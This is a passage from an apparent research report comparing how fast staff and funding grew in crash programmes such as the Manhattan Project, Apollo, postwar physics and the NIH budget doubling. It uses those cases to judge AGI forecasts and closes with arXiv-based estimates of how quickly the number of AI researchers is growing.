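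Contractors provided most of the additional people. They employed 68% of the programme's scientists and engineers in 1960 and 84% in 1966. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* explains that contracting was almost the only way to use the talent already working in the aerospace industry and leading universities. Many of these engineers had worked on aircraft or missiles, so they needed less retraining than the physicists at the Radiation Laboratory.

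The doubling time for NASA's crewed spaceflight group depends heavily on the starting date. American Spacecraft's *Personnel Growth* records 35 scientists and engineers in October 1958 and 1,514 in June 1963, which gives a doubling time of 0.9 years. Measured from December 1958, when the group already had an estimated 175, the doubling time is 1.4 years, because existing NASA staff had joined the new group in those two months. Small organisations often have an early burst like this, and a forecaster who includes it will overestimate how fast a larger one can grow.

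Apollo met Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing within the decade. The engineers had to solve many difficult problems, including how two spacecraft could meet in lunar orbit, but physicists had understood the relevant laws of motion for centuries. The Soviet Union and the United States had also launched people into space before Kennedy set the goal in May 1961.

### American physics after 1945

The crash programmes convinced many American policymakers that physicists were a strategic resource, and the country set out to train more of them. In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, the historian David Kaiser (2012) reports that the number of physics doctorates awarded each year in the United States doubled every 13 years on average between 1890 and 1941. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, nearly twice as fast as in chemistry. By the mid-1950s, universities were awarding as many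 physics doctorates every two years as they had between 1861 and 1929.

A doubling time of 1.7 years looks close to the one for conversion, even though a doctorate takes several years. It is this short partly because the count begins in a wartime trough. At Kaiser's rate, output in 1945 was less than a tenth of output in 1951. After the war, students returned to finish interrupted doctorates, supervisors returned from wartime laboratories, and the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, helped bring more than two million veterans into colleges and universities. Universities could expand quickly while they were filling empty places.

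They could not keep up this pace. Harmon, who analysed records of doctorates for the National Academy of Sciences, found that the number of new physics doctorates stayed at about 500 a year for most of the 1950s. It then rose again at about 7% a year, close to its long-run rate. If the number had kept doubling every 1.7 years after 1951, it would have passed 8,000 a year by 1958.

Kaiser's doubling time also refers to the number of new doctorates each year, which can grow much faster than the number of people working in a field. If a field has 5,000 specialists and gains 100 a year, doubling the intake to 200 raises its annual growth from 2% to only 4%, before departures. Kaiser's figures for all of science and engineering show how large the gap can be. The number of Americans with doctorates in these fields rose from 45,000 in 1950 to 106,000 in 1963, or about 7% a year, in line with the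 7% to 9% in the doctoral example. At that rate the number doubled in 10.5 years, despite one of the most favourable periods for scientific training in the country's history.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States responded with more money for science education, including graduate fellowships. A student who began a doctorate in 1958 would typically have finished in 1963 or later, so most of the effect on the number of specialists came in the mid-1960s. In 1968, American universities awarded more than 1,500 physics doctorates, about three times the level of the 1950s. If the plateau lasted until 1958, output grew by about 12% a year over the next decade, doubling every 6.3 years. That was faster than the long-run rate but much slower than during the recovery after the war.

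Sputnik's effect varied by country. In Britain, physics doctorates grew no faster than doctorates in other subjects during the decade after the launch, and in Canada they grew more slowly. Kaiser found that the Soviet Union matched the American pattern most closely. The technology was the same for every country, so political rivalry and government money probably explain much of the difference.

The expansion also changed how physicists taught. Kaiser describes graduate training as moving from a cottage industry to factory-scale production in the 1950s. Physicists worried that their subject was splitting into specialties and that no one could follow the whole of it. In crowded quantum mechanics courses, many teachers spent less time on what the theory means and more on standard calculations, which are easier to teach and mark in large classes. These courses may have suited the jobs most graduates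 took, but we can't tell from the number of doctorates whether graduates had the same range of skills as before.

Hiring of physicists stopped keeping up with the number of applicants in the late 1960s. Optica reports that nearly 1,000 applicants came to the American Physical Society's annual meeting in 1968, where employers advertised 253 jobs, or about one for every four applicants. At a meeting two years later, 1,010 applicants competed for 63 jobs, or about one for every sixteen. A 1964 report had predicted a crisis around 1970 because there would be too few physicists, but there were too few jobs instead.

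Enrolments then fell as steeply as they had risen. Kaiser compares the pattern to a speculative bubble, in which hope and hype reinforce each other until prices collapse. Cuts in defence and education spending helped cause the fall, and students who had started when jobs were plentiful graduated too late to get them. The cobweb model in the previous section produces similar swings, but much of the demand for physicists came from government and changed for political reasons.

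### Three programmes that fell short

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer project. It aimed to build machines that could reason about knowledge and converse in ordinary language, which would have let Japan overtake American computer companies. A new institute in Tokyo started with about 40 researchers, most on loan from electronics companies, and had about 100 by the late 1980s, a doubling time of between four and five years. Almost all of them were scientists or engineers, and many more people worked on the project inside the companies.

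The project spent more than 50 billion yen over a decade. It produced parallel computers designed for logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules from which the computer derives conclusions. The machines reached roughly the lower end of their speed target, but they couldn't understand language or reason about everyday matters well enough to be useful. The project had no method for getting from fast logical inference to those abilities. People had to write the rules by hand, and nobody knew how to write enough to cover ordinary conversation. Meanwhile, general-purpose computers improved so quickly that companies had little reason to buy specialised ones.

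The American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. The money went to many companies and universities, so there is no single payroll to calculate a doubling time from. DARPA chose three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. It expected these projects to create demand for better chips, computers and AI software, which other parts of the programme would supply.

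The vehicle learned to follow simple roads at up to about 20 kilometres an hour. Shadows and changes in the weather caused errors in its vision software, and DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s. The programme helped develop parallel computing and speech recognition, but it did not achieve the general machine intelligence its planners had described. Its schedule required the demonstrations to use components that other researchers had not yet invented. More engineers could have improved the vehicle, but they could not easily have made up for weak vision methods and slow computers. In 2005 five driverless vehicles with much better sensors, computers and learning software completed a 212-kilometre desert course in a DARPA competition.

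The "war on cancer" was much larger. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and the National Cancer Institute's annual budget rose from about $233 million in 1971 to $815 million in 1977. It doubled every 3.3 years, or every 4.9 years after adjusting for inflation. These figures measure money rather than people. Much of the money paid scientists who already worked in biology and medicine, and it also paid for cancer centres and clinical trials.

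The age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States kept rising until 1991, though some supporters had hoped for a cure by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence. Researchers in 1971 did not know which genes drive cancer or how, and much of the early effort went into searching for viruses that turned out to cause only a minority of human cases. The biologist Sol Spiegelman had objected that an all-out effort would be like attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

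Whether this programme failed depends on the deadline we judge it by. The Federation of American Scientists essay points out that many cancers are now treatable and that the programme produced a great deal of knowledge. As early as 1976, researchers showed that a cancer-causing gene in a virus had come from a normal gene in animal cells. Drugs aimed at the products of particular cancer genes followed about two decades later. The programme helped build the science it had needed at the start, but money did little to shorten the time between discoveries and treatments.

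### Comparing the growth rates

The table collects the figures. Doubling times assume steady growth between the two dates.

| Programme and measure | Start | Peak or end | Years | Doubling time | Share of scientists and engineers | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, contractor employees | Near zero (1942) | 125,310 (1944) | 1.8 | No meaningful figure; spending doubled every 3.3 months | Small; Los Alamos had under 2% of staff | Yes |
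| Los Alamos, residents | 1,500 (1943) | 8,200 (1945) | About 3 | 1.2 years | Unknown; technical soldiers alone about a fifth in 1945 | Yes |
| Radiation Laboratory, staff | 30 (1940) | 3,900 (1945) | 5 | 0.7 years | 100% at first, then lower | Yes |
| NASA and contractors, all staff | 46,700 (1960) | 411,000 (1965) | 5 | 1.6 years | 23%, then 21% | Yes |
| NASA and contractors, scientists and engineers | 10,800 (1960) | 91,700 (1966) | 6 | 1.9 years | 100% | Yes |
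| US physics, doctorates per year | About 40 (1945) | About 500 (1951) | 6 | 1.7 years | 100% | No single goal |
| US scientists and engineers with doctorates | 45,000 (1950) | 106,000 (1963) | 13 | 10.5 years | 100% | No single goal |
| Fifth Generation, institute researchers | About 40 (1982) | About 100 (late 1980s) | About 6 | About 4.5 years | Nearly 100% | Mostly no |
| Strategic Computing, total spending | n/a | About $1 billion (1983–93) | 10 | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly no |
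| War on cancer, institute budget | $233 million (1971) | $815 million (1977) | 6 | 3.3 years | Unknown | Not by 1976 |

The starting figure for physics doctorates is an estimate that combines Kaiser's growth rate with Harmon's plateau.

The programmes that succeeded grew faster than the ones that fell short, so the failures may have been too small or too slow. This explanation is most plausible for the Fifth Generation, since a hundred researchers is a small team for such an ambitious goal. It's less plausible for cancer, where the budget more than tripled and thousands of capable scientists were already available. Growth may have been a result of good prospects as well as a cause of success. NASA could usefully hire 70,000 more engineers because it could divide a Moon rocket into parts and tell each contractor what to build. The Fifth Generation's managers could not have written such specifications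 for a machine that understands language.

### Why famous successes are a biased sample

People who want a large research programme often compare it to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein lists calls for a new Manhattan Project on cancer, AIDS, solar power, global warming, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. He finds that the phrase was rare during the Cold War and became common only after the Soviet Union fell. He also asks why people invoke the war on cancer less often.

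This habit makes crash programmes look more successful than they are. Suppose governments start 20 programmes and five succeed. If people remember all five successes but only three of the 15 failures, they will think the success rate is 63% (five of eight) when it is really 25%. The true rate is unknown because nobody has a complete list of crash programmes, and even the failures described above are famous.

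Studying Apollo alone can show how a successful Moon programme expanded, but not how often such expansions succeed. The Soviet Union also tried to land people on the Moon in the 1960s, with experienced rocket engineers and a head start in human spaceflight, but all four test launches of its N1 rocket failed between 1969 and 1972.

Governments also choose when to begin. The United States began spending heavily on the bomb only after calculations showed that it was probably feasible, and rockets had already reached space when NASA hired 400,000 people. Similarly, in the new fields that Snodin and Kinniment studied, prototypes usually appeared before a field became self-sustaining. If large sums tend to arrive when a technology is nearly ready, some of the progress that follows would have happened with less money, though probably later, and we cannot tell how much later from the dates alone.

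This argument is more encouraging for AI in one respect: investors increased their spending after AI systems had begun to work, so the field may have been selected for readiness in the same way. But the investors saw that current systems were useful and improving, which is weaker evidence that AGI is close than the bomb calculations were that a weapon would work.

### Support staff and borrowed specialists

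Total headcounts also overstate how relevant these programmes are to research. At NASA, fewer than one in four workers was a scientist or engineer. Even that group included many people who would not count as research specialists, because NASA's definition covered ordinary professional posts in science and engineering.

Counting support staff does not always inflate the growth rate. Between 1960 and 1966, NASA's total workforce and its number of scientists and engineers both grew about 8.5-fold, because the specialists' share hardly changed. Counting support staff therefore made the programme look four times larger without making its growth look faster. In the crewed spaceflight group, however, scientists and engineers fell from 78% of staff to 45%, so the total grew faster than the number of specialists. A forecaster needs to know how the mix of staff changed, as well as what it was at the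 programme's peak.

Wartime conditions also made conversion easier. Universities released their staff, the Army assigned technical soldiers to Los Alamos, and many scientists believed that Germany might build a bomb first. AI companies can't draft anyone, although they can offer very high pay and access to computing power. The wartime laboratories borrowed people for only a few years, so other research and teaching could wait. A longer AI programme would have to replace people who left and keep universities supplied with teachers.

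How fast a field can grow also depends on its starting size. The Radiation Laboratory could double in a few months because it needed only dozens of people at first, and later hundreds, from a large national pool. NASA began with more than 10,000 scientists and engineers, and its fast growth lasted about four years. A field that already employs a large share of the suitable people is less able to repeat either expansion.

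### Whether AI resembles the successes

In November 2024, a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer Apollo as the model for an American effort, because it was public and civilian and because AGI, unlike the bomb, would have many uses. They estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American economic output a year, equivalent to about $100 billion today. Epoch AI has used a similar comparison to estimate how much computing power a national project could buy.

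Both models assume that the people running an AGI programme would know what to build. The Manhattan Project needed enough uranium or plutonium to sustain a chain reaction and a way to bring it together quickly. Apollo needed to land two people on the Moon and bring them back. Engineers could divide these goals into smaller tasks and test whether each part worked. AGI has no agreed test of success, and no theory predicts how much computing power or which training method would produce it. If the remaining obstacles are unknown, a large AI programme might look more like the Fifth Generation, with capable people making good progress on a method that does not lead to the goal.

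The best reply is that AI researchers may already have the method. For several years, developers have made systems more capable largely by training similar kinds of models with more computing power and data. Chessen and Martell describe this as following scaling laws, the regular relationships between training resources and model performance. If scaling these methods, along with the kinds of improvements engineers already know how to make, is enough for AGI, then AI in the 2020s is more like Apollo in 1961 than cancer research in 1971. The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing would also be poor comparisons, because their researchers had no method that improved so reliably with scale.

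AI could also be a mixed case, in which scaling takes developers most of the way and a concentrated research effort solves the few remaining problems. The switch to implosion at Los Alamos shows that a programme with a known goal can run into a serious research problem and still finish on time. Solving the remaining problems this way would be difficult if they needed new ideas that came decades apart, as with cancer.

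If scaling is enough, though, the crash programmes give less support to arguments based on the growing number of specialists. The Manhattan Project spent twenty times as much on Oak Ridge and Hanford as on Los Alamos, which could not finish a bomb until the plants had made enough material. A similar AI programme would depend mainly on how fast companies could build data centres, chip factories and power plants, and might need only a moderate number of experienced researchers. If scaling isn't enough, the supply of specialists matters much more, but then the closest precedents are the programmes that missed their deadlines.

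## What happened when research funding jumped

Governments tended to launch successful crash programmes when the technology was nearly ready, so their history can't show how much of the progress came from the money. Economists get closer to an answer by studying research budgets that rose suddenly. In the cases they have examined, extra money affected pay and recruitment quickly but took much longer to produce trained specialists and discoveries.

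### Separating cause from trend

When a field's budget and its published results both grow steadily, say by 8% a year, it is hard to tell whether the money is producing the results, promising results are attracting the money, or a new instrument is driving both. A sudden jump in funding is more informative if it happens for a reason unrelated to the field's prospects, such as an arms race or a bargain in Congress. Economists can then check whether pay, hiring and output departed from their earlier paths, and whether similar fields without extra money changed in the same way.

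Few funding jumps are completely unrelated to a field's prospects, because politicians prefer to fund research that looks promising. Comparing fields can also mislead, because if the favoured field hires people away from the others, the gap between them reflects that movement as well as any new research. Slow effects are the hardest to measure, because so much else changes over 20 years that it is difficult to trace a discovery to one budget.

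### How much of the money goes into pay

Paul Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from a simple identity. If scientists are the only input, research spending E equals the number of scientists N multiplied by their average wage w:

E = N × w

A government that doubles research spending could double the number of scientists, but if no more scientists are available, wages double instead and the amount of research stays the same.

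Austan Goolsbee looked for this effect in American pay data in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending is pay, and he found that federal spending raised scientists' wages significantly. During the military build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. Goolsbee estimated, as Romer reports, that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. If a laboratory spent its whole budget on physicists, an 11% larger budget would then pay for only 4.5% more of them (1.11 / 1.062).

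The differences between occupations make it more likely that federal spending caused the rises. The journalist Postrel reports in *rerouting the pork barrel* that Goolsbee found large effects for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did little defence work and did not get the same rises.

Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of how well government research spending works may be 30% to 50% too high. Correcting for this would lower the estimates by 23% to 33%, so most of the estimated effect would remain. But federal spending also raised wages at companies that received no federal money, so some of the government's extra research replaced research those companies would have done.

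### Romer's case for subsidising supply

Romer used these findings to criticise 20 years of American policy. The government had subsidised companies' demand for researchers through tax credits and grants without checking whether universities would train more of them. He estimated that raising research spending by 1% of economic output, then about $100 billion a year, would require roughly 500,000 more workers, assuming pay and equipment cost $200,000 for each.

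He thought undergraduate teaching was the main bottleneck. A university with a fixed number of professors in each department has little reason to let science courses grow at the expense of other subjects. Among white American students, 12% planned to major in natural sciences but only 8% graduated in them, and for engineering the share fell from 9% to 5%. Science departments also marked more strictly. In a sample of selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English.

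This evidence is indirect, since students also leave science because they find it difficult or prefer something else. Romer's figures for doctorates support him better. American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in natural sciences and engineering in 1986 and 19,000 in 1995. US citizens accounted for about 2,000 of the increase and foreign students for about 4,500. Graduate schools could expand, but they had to find most of the additional students abroad.

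Romer proposed paying universities about $10,000 for each additional science or engineering graduate. He also suggested offering promising school-leavers $20,000 a year for three years of later graduate study. If their first degree took four years, the earliest recipients would finish about seven years after the offer. He cited Britain as an example of rapid expansion. The share of 24-year-olds there with such degrees rose from 2.9% in 1975 to 8.5% about two decades later. Even there, the share took about 13 years to double. Such subsidies could help a country that wants more researchers in the 2040s, but they would do little for an AI project due in five years.

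### The doubling of the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of biomedical research. Between 1998 and 2003 its annual budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Supporters in Congress had wanted to double it over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. According to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, biomedical scientists did not foresee the size or speed of the increase, so they could not have trained or hired people in advance.

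The NIH budget was already growing, so the jump was smaller than "doubling" suggests. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) calculate in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the budget rose by 76% after consumer price inflation, compared with 40% over the decade from 1987 to 1997. At the earlier pace it would have grown by about 18% in five years, so the NIH ended up with about 50% more than the old trend would have given it. In *The writing on the wall*, which doesn't adjust its figures for inflation, growth rose from an average of 9% a year to nearly 15%, leaving the budget only about 30% above trend. The unexpected part of the increase was therefore about 30% to 50%.

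The NIH gave out more and larger grants. Between 1997 and 2003, it increased the number of new projects funded by R01s, its standard grants for a scientist and a research team, by 30%. The average grant for these projects rose by 59% before adjusting for inflation, from about $217,000 to $345,000.

The workforce grew much less than the budget. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the number of postdoctoral researchers in the biological sciences rose by 18% during the doubling and the number of senior life science faculty by 13%. Spending rose by 66% after adjusting for the prices that biomedical laboratories pay. The workforce counts leave out graduate students and technicians and include people whom the NIH did not fund, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the money went into pay, equipment and larger budgets for existing laboratories.

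### Who filled the new posts

Laboratories needed people immediately, but a student who started a biomedical doctorate in 1999 would typically have finished in 2005 or later. Much of the growth in postdoctoral researchers therefore came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also earned their doctorates abroad. This may help explain why the supply of researchers looks more flexible here than in Goolsbee's study, since university biologists can recruit from anywhere, while defence laboratories often hire only US citizens.

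American universities also took in more students. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) compared enrolment with pay, jobs and NIH support from 1999 to 2010. NIH grants create jobs for scientists and also pay for graduate students. To isolate the effect of pay and jobs, the paper used earlier changes in drug companies' research spending, which raises demand for scientists but funds few students directly.

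They found that a 1% rise in biomedical scientists' pay, relative to pay in other jobs open to biology and chemistry graduates, increased enrolment by about 3.4% in the same year. For each additional student with NIH support, about one additional student started graduate study. Pay and job growth six years later, when these students would be looking for work, had no detectable effect on enrolment. Students therefore behaved roughly as the cobweb model assumes, although the enrolment estimates rest on only eight yearly observations.

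The 3.4% response applies to people entering training, so it can look large beside Goolsbee's inelastic supply while adding little to the workforce. On average over the period, about 20,400 students started full-time graduate study each year, universities awarded about 8,300 doctorates, and about 280,000 people worked in biomedical research occupations. Raising enrolment by 3.4% adds about 700 students. If 41% of them finish, matching the ratio of doctorates to starters, the field gains about 280 people with doctorates six years later, or 0.1% of its workforce. Each later intake would add a similar number if the higher pay lasted.

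Even this may overstate the gain. When the share of students with NIH support rose by 1%, the number of doctorates six years later fell by nearly 2% relative to enrolment. When money was plentiful, departments may have admitted weaker students or more students who only wanted a master's degree. Generous funding also seemed to delay students who were close to finishing. The completion estimates use just five yearly observations, so they are better evidence that enrolment can overstate future supply than of how large the difference is.

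### When the growth stopped

Congress raised the NIH budget by only 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and then stopped raising it. Consumer price inflation reduced the budget's value by 6.6% between 2004 and 2007. Meanwhile, the students and junior researchers who had joined during the boom were starting to apply for their own grants. Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for R01 and equivalent grants show how their chances of winning one changed.

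| R01 and equivalent grants | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential first-time recipients: applications | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Potential first-time recipients: awards | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Potential first-time recipients: success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Previously funded scientists: applications | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Previously funded scientists: awards | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
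| Previously funded scientists: success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

In 2006 the NIH had about twice its 1998 budget, before adjusting for inflation, but it made fewer of these awards to both groups. The number of first-time recipients fell to 10% below its level before the doubling.

Success rates fell partly because scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied more often. If we count people instead of applications, the share of previously funded scientists who won a grant fell from 40% in 1998 to 30% in 2006. Because they applied more often, scientists spent more time writing proposals and had less time to review other people's. Projects could also start a year late while their leaders revised a rejected application.

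Freeman and Van Reenen explain the bust by comparing scientists to factory equipment. A company that wants more machines buys many at first, then only enough to replace the ones that wear out. Suppose a field has 10,000 scientists and 5% leave each year. It needs 500 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If it grows to 20,000 in five equal yearly steps, it needs 2,900 newcomers in the fifth year: 2,000 for growth and 900 to replace people who leave. In the sixth year it needs only 1,000. Openings for newcomers fall by about two-thirds even though nobody has cut the budget.

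They also argue that rapid growth is wasteful, because setting up five laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of setting up one. A government that expanded gradually could get more research for the same money. This argument is a good one when applied to medical research with no fixed end date, but a company racing to build AGI might accept the waste to get a result sooner.

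The doubling also did little to help young scientists become independent. The average age at a first R01 grant was 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen do not attribute this long trend to the doubling, but they point out that the NIH did not use the extra money to reverse it. Older scientists ran most of the laboratories, and younger ones worked in them as postdoctoral researchers.

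The squeeze was still going on in 2014, when Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues estimated in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* that the NIH had at least 25% less money than in 2003, after inflation. They attribute the field's problems to a belief that it would always grow. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the research, so a successful scientist trains many more people than are needed as replacements, and any budget increase quickly creates a need for another one.

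Alberts and colleagues believe the resulting competition makes scientists more cautious and leaves them less time to think. They base this on long experience and discussions with other scientists, and they do not measure how much research slowed. Their view carries some weight because two of them, Marc Kirschner and Harold Varmus, co-wrote a 1993 editorial in *Science* that argued for doubling the budget.

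### Whether discoveries came faster

Most biomedical scientists believe the doubling produced knowledge faster, but Freeman and Van Reenen found little clear evidence of it. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine's share of American scientific papers did not grow between 1995 and 2005, even though their share of basic research funding did.

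Paper counts can miss improvements in quality, and data that end in 2005 can't capture research that takes a decade. We also don't know how many papers scientists would have published without the money. The evidence rules out a quick surge in papers roughly proportional to the budget, but not a moderate or delayed gain.

Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar in ability, so any later difference probably comes from the grant. Winning led to only slightly more publications, with a larger effect for younger scientists. The study measures the effect of one grant on one scientist, who might have found other money without it. A larger total budget could have a greater effect, because it leaves fewer scientists without any funding.

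Two decades after the doubling, Sampat (2023) called its effects "mixed, at best" in *Doubling Down*. He accepts that NIH research contributes to medicine, noting that about a quarter of important drugs received late-stage contributions from NIH funding. But forecasters need to know how much the last billion dollars adds, which can be little even when a programme is very valuable on average.

### Wartime contracts and the space race

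In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat examined the research contracts the US government signed with universities and companies during the Second World War. They compared places and technologies that received a lot of this money with others that received little, before and after the war. Patenting grew faster in the heavily funded groups, and the gap kept widening long after the contracts ended. High-technology employment also grew in the heavily funded places.

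The war determined when the money arrived, which makes the comparison more reliable, but officials still chose contractors who were already capable. Many of the same places also won military work during the Cold War, so the wartime jump may not explain all of their later growth. If inventors moved to where the money was, the local gains would also be larger than the national gain.

Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied the space race in *Moonshot* (2023). Apollo contracts went to places with suitable industries, which might have grown anyway. To get around this, they used American intelligence reports on Soviet space technology to identify places whose earlier inventions happened to match what the United States would need to compete. NASA's research spending increased manufacturing output, employment and investment in space-related industries in those places. The growth began during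 the 1960s and continued after the space race ended.

The estimated gains were about as large as those from other government spending. When a government pays local factories, local output rises whatever it orders. The study therefore gives good evidence that Apollo helped industry grow, but little reason to think that research money has an unusually large effect on the wider economy.

### Which effects come first

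The studies fit together better when we arrange their results by time.

| Response to extra money | Typical delay | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Within a few years | Goolsbee on the defence build-up |
| Recruitment from abroad | Within a few years | Foreign postdoctoral researchers during the NIH doubling |
| More graduate students | The same year | Blume-Kohout and Clack |
| More new doctorates | Six years or more | Blume-Kohout and Clack |
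| More scientists leading their own laboratories | A decade or more | Age at first NIH grant |
| More inventions and new industries | Years to decades | Wartime contracts and the space race |

A student who was 23 in 1999 would have reached the 2005 average age for a first R01 grant in about 2019, 16 years after the doubling ended, but could have done useful research under a senior scientist much earlier. The shorter delays matter most if AI progress depends mainly on carrying out experiments, and the longer delays matter most if it depends on more people leading their own lines of research.

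Some disagreements are not only about timing. Romer wanted the government to train more scientists, while Alberts and colleagues wanted fewer students to start biomedical doctorates. Both had evidence, because the United States could have too few engineers for industry and too many biologists seeking university posts. A count of all scientists would hide both problems. The long-run studies also look more favourable than the NIH evidence, perhaps partly because wartime contractors were developing new technologies such as radar, while much of the NIH money enlarged a mature system. But patents in a funded place and papers across a whole country are different measures, so we can't say how much of the contrast is real.

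### How private AI funding differs

AI companies can use new money faster than universities can. They don't need to wait for reviewers to approve a grant, and they can retrain a physicist in much less time than a biology doctorate takes. Equipment made up only 5% to 7% of American university research spending in the 1990s, so higher pay could absorb much of any increase in funding. Pay can absorb less of an AI company's budget because these companies also spend heavily on computing, though a chip shortage would raise prices and absorb some of the new money too.

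Private money does less than NIH grants to train beginners. The grants pay for graduate students directly, which is why enrolment rose almost one for one with the number of students the NIH supported. When AI companies offer higher salaries, more students may want to enter the field, but universities still have to pay for the extra places. The companies may also hire the professors who would have taught these students.

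AI's own funding boom is also harder to learn from. Congress doubled the NIH budget largely for political reasons, but AI investors were responding to progress, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of their money.

The NIH's budget levelled off after five years, and AI investors could stop increasing their spending just as suddenly. Companies would then need far fewer new researchers almost immediately, even if they kept everyone they employed. But students who began AI doctorates during the boom would keep graduating for another five years or so.

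## How fast the number of AI researchers has grown

There is no official register of AI researchers, so estimates of their number rely on the names on research papers, the doctorates universities award and the staff numbers of companies. Estimates of annual growth range from 7% to more than 150%, mostly because they differ in who counts as a researcher.

Forecasters wanted such a count well before the current boom. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published initial findings in *How Big is the Field of Artificial Intelligence?* MIRI wanted the count for the same reason Davidson uses researcher-years. Money, computing power and researcher-years adjusted for quality should predict progress better than calendar time does, though adjusting for quality is still the hardest part.

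### Authors of research papers

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent count in *Behind the Paper Explosion*. They counted everyone named on at least one computer science paper in a given year on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them formally. To compare people's output, they split the credit for each paper equally, so each author of a four-person paper is credited with a quarter of a paper.

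| Authors on arXiv computer science papers | Number | Papers per author, 2021 | Papers per author, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in both 2021 and 2025 | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 |
| Published in 2021 but not 2025 | 87,539 | 0.342 | n/a |
| First arXiv computer science paper after 2021 | 203,928 | n/a | 0.328 |
| Earlier authors who returned after missing 2021 | 36,574 | n/a | 0.493 |

The first two rows add up to 155,620 authors in 2021, and the first, third and fourth rows add up to 308,583 in 2025. The number of authors therefore nearly doubled in four years, growing about 19% a year.

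More than half of the 2021 authors had no paper in 2025, and two-thirds of the 2025 authors were new since 2021. About 131,000 people, or more than four in ten of the 2025 authors, posted their first arXiv computer science paper that year. Of all authors in their first year, 57% had credit for less than a quarter of a paper, usually because they shared a single paper with at least four other people.

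Newcomers made up 66% of authors in 2025 but earned 44% of the credit. People who published in both years made up 22% of authors and also earned 44% of the credit. A count of authors therefore consists mostly of newcomers, many of whom are not yet specialists.

### AI authors compared with everyone else

These totals cover all of computer science, including databases, networks and programming languages. Li and colleagues count eight arXiv categories as AI, including machine learning, computer vision, language processing and robotics. Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the number of computer science authors grew at a continuous rate of 20.5% a year, and the number of AI authors grew at 29.5%. A continuous rate of 29.5% equals annual growth of 34%, so the number of AI authors doubled every 2.3 years.

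The same kind of calculation gives growth rates for other groups of authors.

| Group of authors | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, arXiv | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | 6% | 11.6 years |
| Mathematics, arXiv | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | 8% | 9.5 years |
| Computer science, formal publications | 2010–12 to 2021–23 | 7% | 10.4 years |
| Computer science, arXiv | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | 23% | 3.4 years |
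| Computer science, arXiv | 2021 to 2025 | 19% | 4.0 years |
| AI categories, arXiv | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | 34% | 2.3 years |
| ICLR, all submissions | 2017 to 2025 | 50% | 1.7 years |

ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is one of the main conferences on neural networks. The number of people submitting papers to it rose 25-fold in eight years. This is close to the growth rate in the conversion example of the supervision model, but some of the growth must come from existing AI researchers who began submitting once the conference had become prestigious.

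A similar problem affects all the arXiv figures, because computer scientists increasingly post their papers there. The number of authors in DBLP, the database of computer science journals and conferences used to count formal publications, grew by only 7% a year. Between 2010 and 2023, the share of DBLP authors with an arXiv paper rose by 25 percentage points. If that share had gone from 10% to 35%, for example, the number of arXiv authors would have risen 3.5-fold even with no new researchers.

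We can make only a rough correction for AI. If the number of AI authors in formal publications also grew about nine percentage points a year faster than the number of other computer scientists, it grew by about 17% a year and doubled every 4.4 years. This assumes that AI researchers took up arXiv at the same pace as other computer scientists. If they took it up faster, 17% is too high.

Longer author lists could also inflate the count, but they explain only a little of the growth. The average arXiv computer science paper had 2.6 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.8 in 2023–2025. The number of people listed as first author, who in computer science have usually done the most work, grew 21% a year up to 2021–2023, almost as fast as the total number of authors, which grew 23% a year.

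In Davidson's method, timelines would shorten only if growth accelerated. The number of arXiv computer science authors instead grew more slowly after 2021, by 19% a year compared with 23% over the longer period. If AI and the rest of computer science had each kept growing at a constant rate, total growth would have sped up as the faster-growing part became larger. At least one of them must have slowed, and AI accounts for about two-thirds of the papers. The field is growing fast, but the author counts give no sign that its growth is accelerating.

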